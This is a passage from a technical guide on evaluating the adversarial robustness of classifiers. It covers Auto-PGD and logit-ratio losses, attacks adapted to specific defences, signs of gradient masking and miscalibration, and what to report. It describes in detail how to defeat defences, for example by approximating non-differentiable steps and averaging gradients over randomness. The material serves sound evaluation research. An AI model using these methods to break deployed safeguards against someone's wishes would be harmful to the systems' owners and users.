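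4. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

The second condition in step 3 breaks the loops that can trap PGD with a fixed step.

The targeted logit ratio divides the margin between the correct class $y$ and the target $t$ by a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \frac12\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. For scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1, with the first class correct and the second as the target, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Like the untargeted ratio, the loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. The formula needs at least four classes, so a model with two or three needs a different loss.

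Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 models trained for max-norm robustness suggests that the loss matters more than the step-size rule. The best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the untargeted logit ratio. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively. Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on models with masked gradients, where an extreme fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best.

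### Attacks adapted to the model

A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Almost all the papers proposing these defences had tested them with adapted attacks, but they often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

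The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known tools:

- Run the gradient through the whole model, including any preprocessing. This applied to seven of the thirteen defences.
- If one component has no useful gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only. For a step that rounds pixel values, the code can pretend that the step changes nothing.
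- If the model contains randomness, average the gradient over several random draws.
- If the model tries to detect adversarial inputs, pick a natural image from another class and search for a perturbation that reproduces its internal features.
- Use a loss whose maximum really is an error. The example in which cross-entropy prefers a correctly classified point breaks this rule.

One of the thirteen defences replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient gives little information about where errors lie. The adversarial inputs still exist, and a search that relies less on the exact gradient can find them.

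Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the training attack can't reliably find errors in the modified model, training against it does little to make the model robust to stronger attacks.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that attacks adapted to a particular defense cannot be automated. This is compatible with using AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein present only as a minimal test. For an ordinary network trained with PGD or TRADES, AutoAttack plus the checks below is usually enough. A model with preprocessing, randomness, a detector or an unusual activation function needs an attack written for it.

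### Signs of gradient masking

#### Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy

Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so worst-case accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM, and at the end of training its accuracy was 75.43% on clean images and 94.22% under FGSM. FGSM must have corrected the model's answer on at least 18.8% of the images. Accuracy was 1.49% under PGD-10 and 0.00% under Auto-PGD. Monitoring during single-step training should catch this collapse earlier.

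Higher accuracy under attack than on clean inputs proves that the attack is failing, but not that the model has no robustness. The checkpoint that early stopping selected in the same run had 81.96% accuracy on clean inputs and 94.26% under FGSM, but it still had 41.56% under Auto-PGD.

#### A weak and a strong attack disagree widely

Testing only with PGD can rank two networks in the wrong order. The large MART network of Gowal and colleagues had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. A TRADES network of the same size, also trained with extra data, had 67.16% under 40-step PGD and 65.87% under the stronger set. The MART network was therefore about four points ahead under PGD but about five points behind under the stronger attacks.

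Accuracy is normally somewhat lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the drop from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack was between 2.0 and 6.3 points for 19 of the 21 methods. The exceptions were two single-step methods, SSAT and ELLE, with drops of 13.1 and 14.7 points. On this evidence, a drop of more than about seven points is worth investigating.

#### The scale of the outputs hides the gradient

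Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its predictions, but it can make an attack fail. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* showed this on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The study divided a trained model's scores by a very small number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Average confidence on clean reviews rose from 97.08% to 99.98%.

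The table shows accuracy in per cent under an attack that replaces words with synonyms, before and after the correction described below.

| Model | Clean | Under attack | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 20.42 | – |
| Same model, scores scaled up | 88.96 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| Same model, scores scaled down | 88.96 | 25.17 | 27.58 |
| Danskin's descent direction | 87.90 | 61.07 | 23.08 |

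The attack chooses words by how much they change the predicted probability. When that probability stays close to 100% whatever the word, the attack has almost no information for choosing between words. This attack needs no gradients, so using a gradient-free attack is not enough to avoid the problem.

The correction has three steps:

1. On held-out data, find the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy when the scores are divided by $T$.
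2. Run the attack on the model with its scores divided by $T$.
3. Test the original model on the adversarial inputs that the attack found.

This failed for the scaled-down model. Searching directly for the temperature that makes the attack strongest lowered that model's accuracy to 20.86%, so several temperatures are worth trying.

The last row of the table shows that scores can be inflated unintentionally. The study traced the overconfidence to the step in Danskin's descent direction that normalises the weight gradient. Adding the same normalisation to ordinary training raised measured accuracy under attack to 53.03%, and the correction brought it back to 21.36%.

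Croce and Hein saw the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 model. Its scores were so large that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

### The checks in order

1. Keep the data apart. Select checkpoints and settings on held-out training images, and use the test images once, at the end. Gowal and colleagues recommend a strong attack for the selection too, since MART can mislead a weak one.

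2. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and tune the step size first. The check of the search on training inputs doesn't replace this, because robustness on the training images may not carry over to new ones.

3. Change the loss, even if accuracy has levelled off. Include cross-entropy, the logit ratio and a targeted margin for each wrong class. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

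4. Raise the test budget, for example to 16, 32, 64 and 128/255. Accuracy should never rise, because each budget contains the smaller ones. At 128/255, where every image can become the same grey, accuracy on ten equally common classes can't truly exceed 10%. At a budget of 1, any image can become any other, and accuracy should reach zero. If it levels off higher, the attack is broken or the gradients are masked.

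5. Run a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack. If it finds errors on many images that survived all the gradient attacks, the gradients are misleading, and the model needs an adapted attack.

6. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds. Pan and Yao report 32.46% ± 25.27 under AutoAttack for ELLE over three runs. That would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so a single run could have made the method look either respectable or useless.

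Gowal and colleagues' 2019 study of attacks shows why steps 2 and 3 both matter. They attacked a public TRADES model for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps (public leaderboard) | 1,000 | 56.53% |
| Tuned PGD, 20 restarts of 50 steps | 1,000 | 54.05% |
| Tuned PGD, 180 restarts of 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 53.70% |
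| MultiTargeted, 20 restarts of 1,000 steps per class | 180,000 | 53.07% |
| Worst result per image over all their attacks | – | 53.05% |

Tuning lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for the same amount of computation. Changing the loss lowered it by a further 0.63 points, even after another 179,000 gradient computations had lowered it by only 0.35 and the attack seemed to have converged. The two attacks ranked in the opposite order on the public MNIST model, so it is hard to know in advance which kind of effort is needed for a given model.

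### What to report

Robust accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both papers state:

- the norm and the budget, for training as well as testing, since training with a slightly larger budget can raise robust accuracy;
- the attack, with its losses, steps, step size and restarts;
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, because robust overfitting can cost several points by the end of training;
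- the weight decay, which can reverse the order of TRADES and PGD training;
- any extra data, which helped raise the accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' 70-layer network under AutoAttack from 57.20% to 65.88%;
- clean accuracy, without which nobody can see what the robustness cost.

The network design, the number of training runs and the spread between them belong in the report too. All of this fits in a few lines. For Pan and Yao's PGD training with weight averaging, it would read:

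```
CIFAR-10, maximum norm, eps = 8/255; ResNet-18, no extra data
SGD, 100 epochs, weight decay 0.0005, label smoothing 0.4
checkpoint: highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images
clean 82.36 ± 0.32, AutoAttack 50.49 ± 0.15 (three runs)
```

The ranking of two models by robust accuracy can depend on the attack. In the same benchmark, SSAT and PGD training without weight averaging have similar clean accuracy, at 84.80% and 85.35%. SSAT has higher robust accuracy under 50-step PGD (51.46% to 46.31%) but lower under AutoAttack (38.33% to 44.33%). If a table gave only the PGD figures and labeled them "robust accuracy", a reader would choose SSAT, which is six points worse under AutoAttack, the stronger test.
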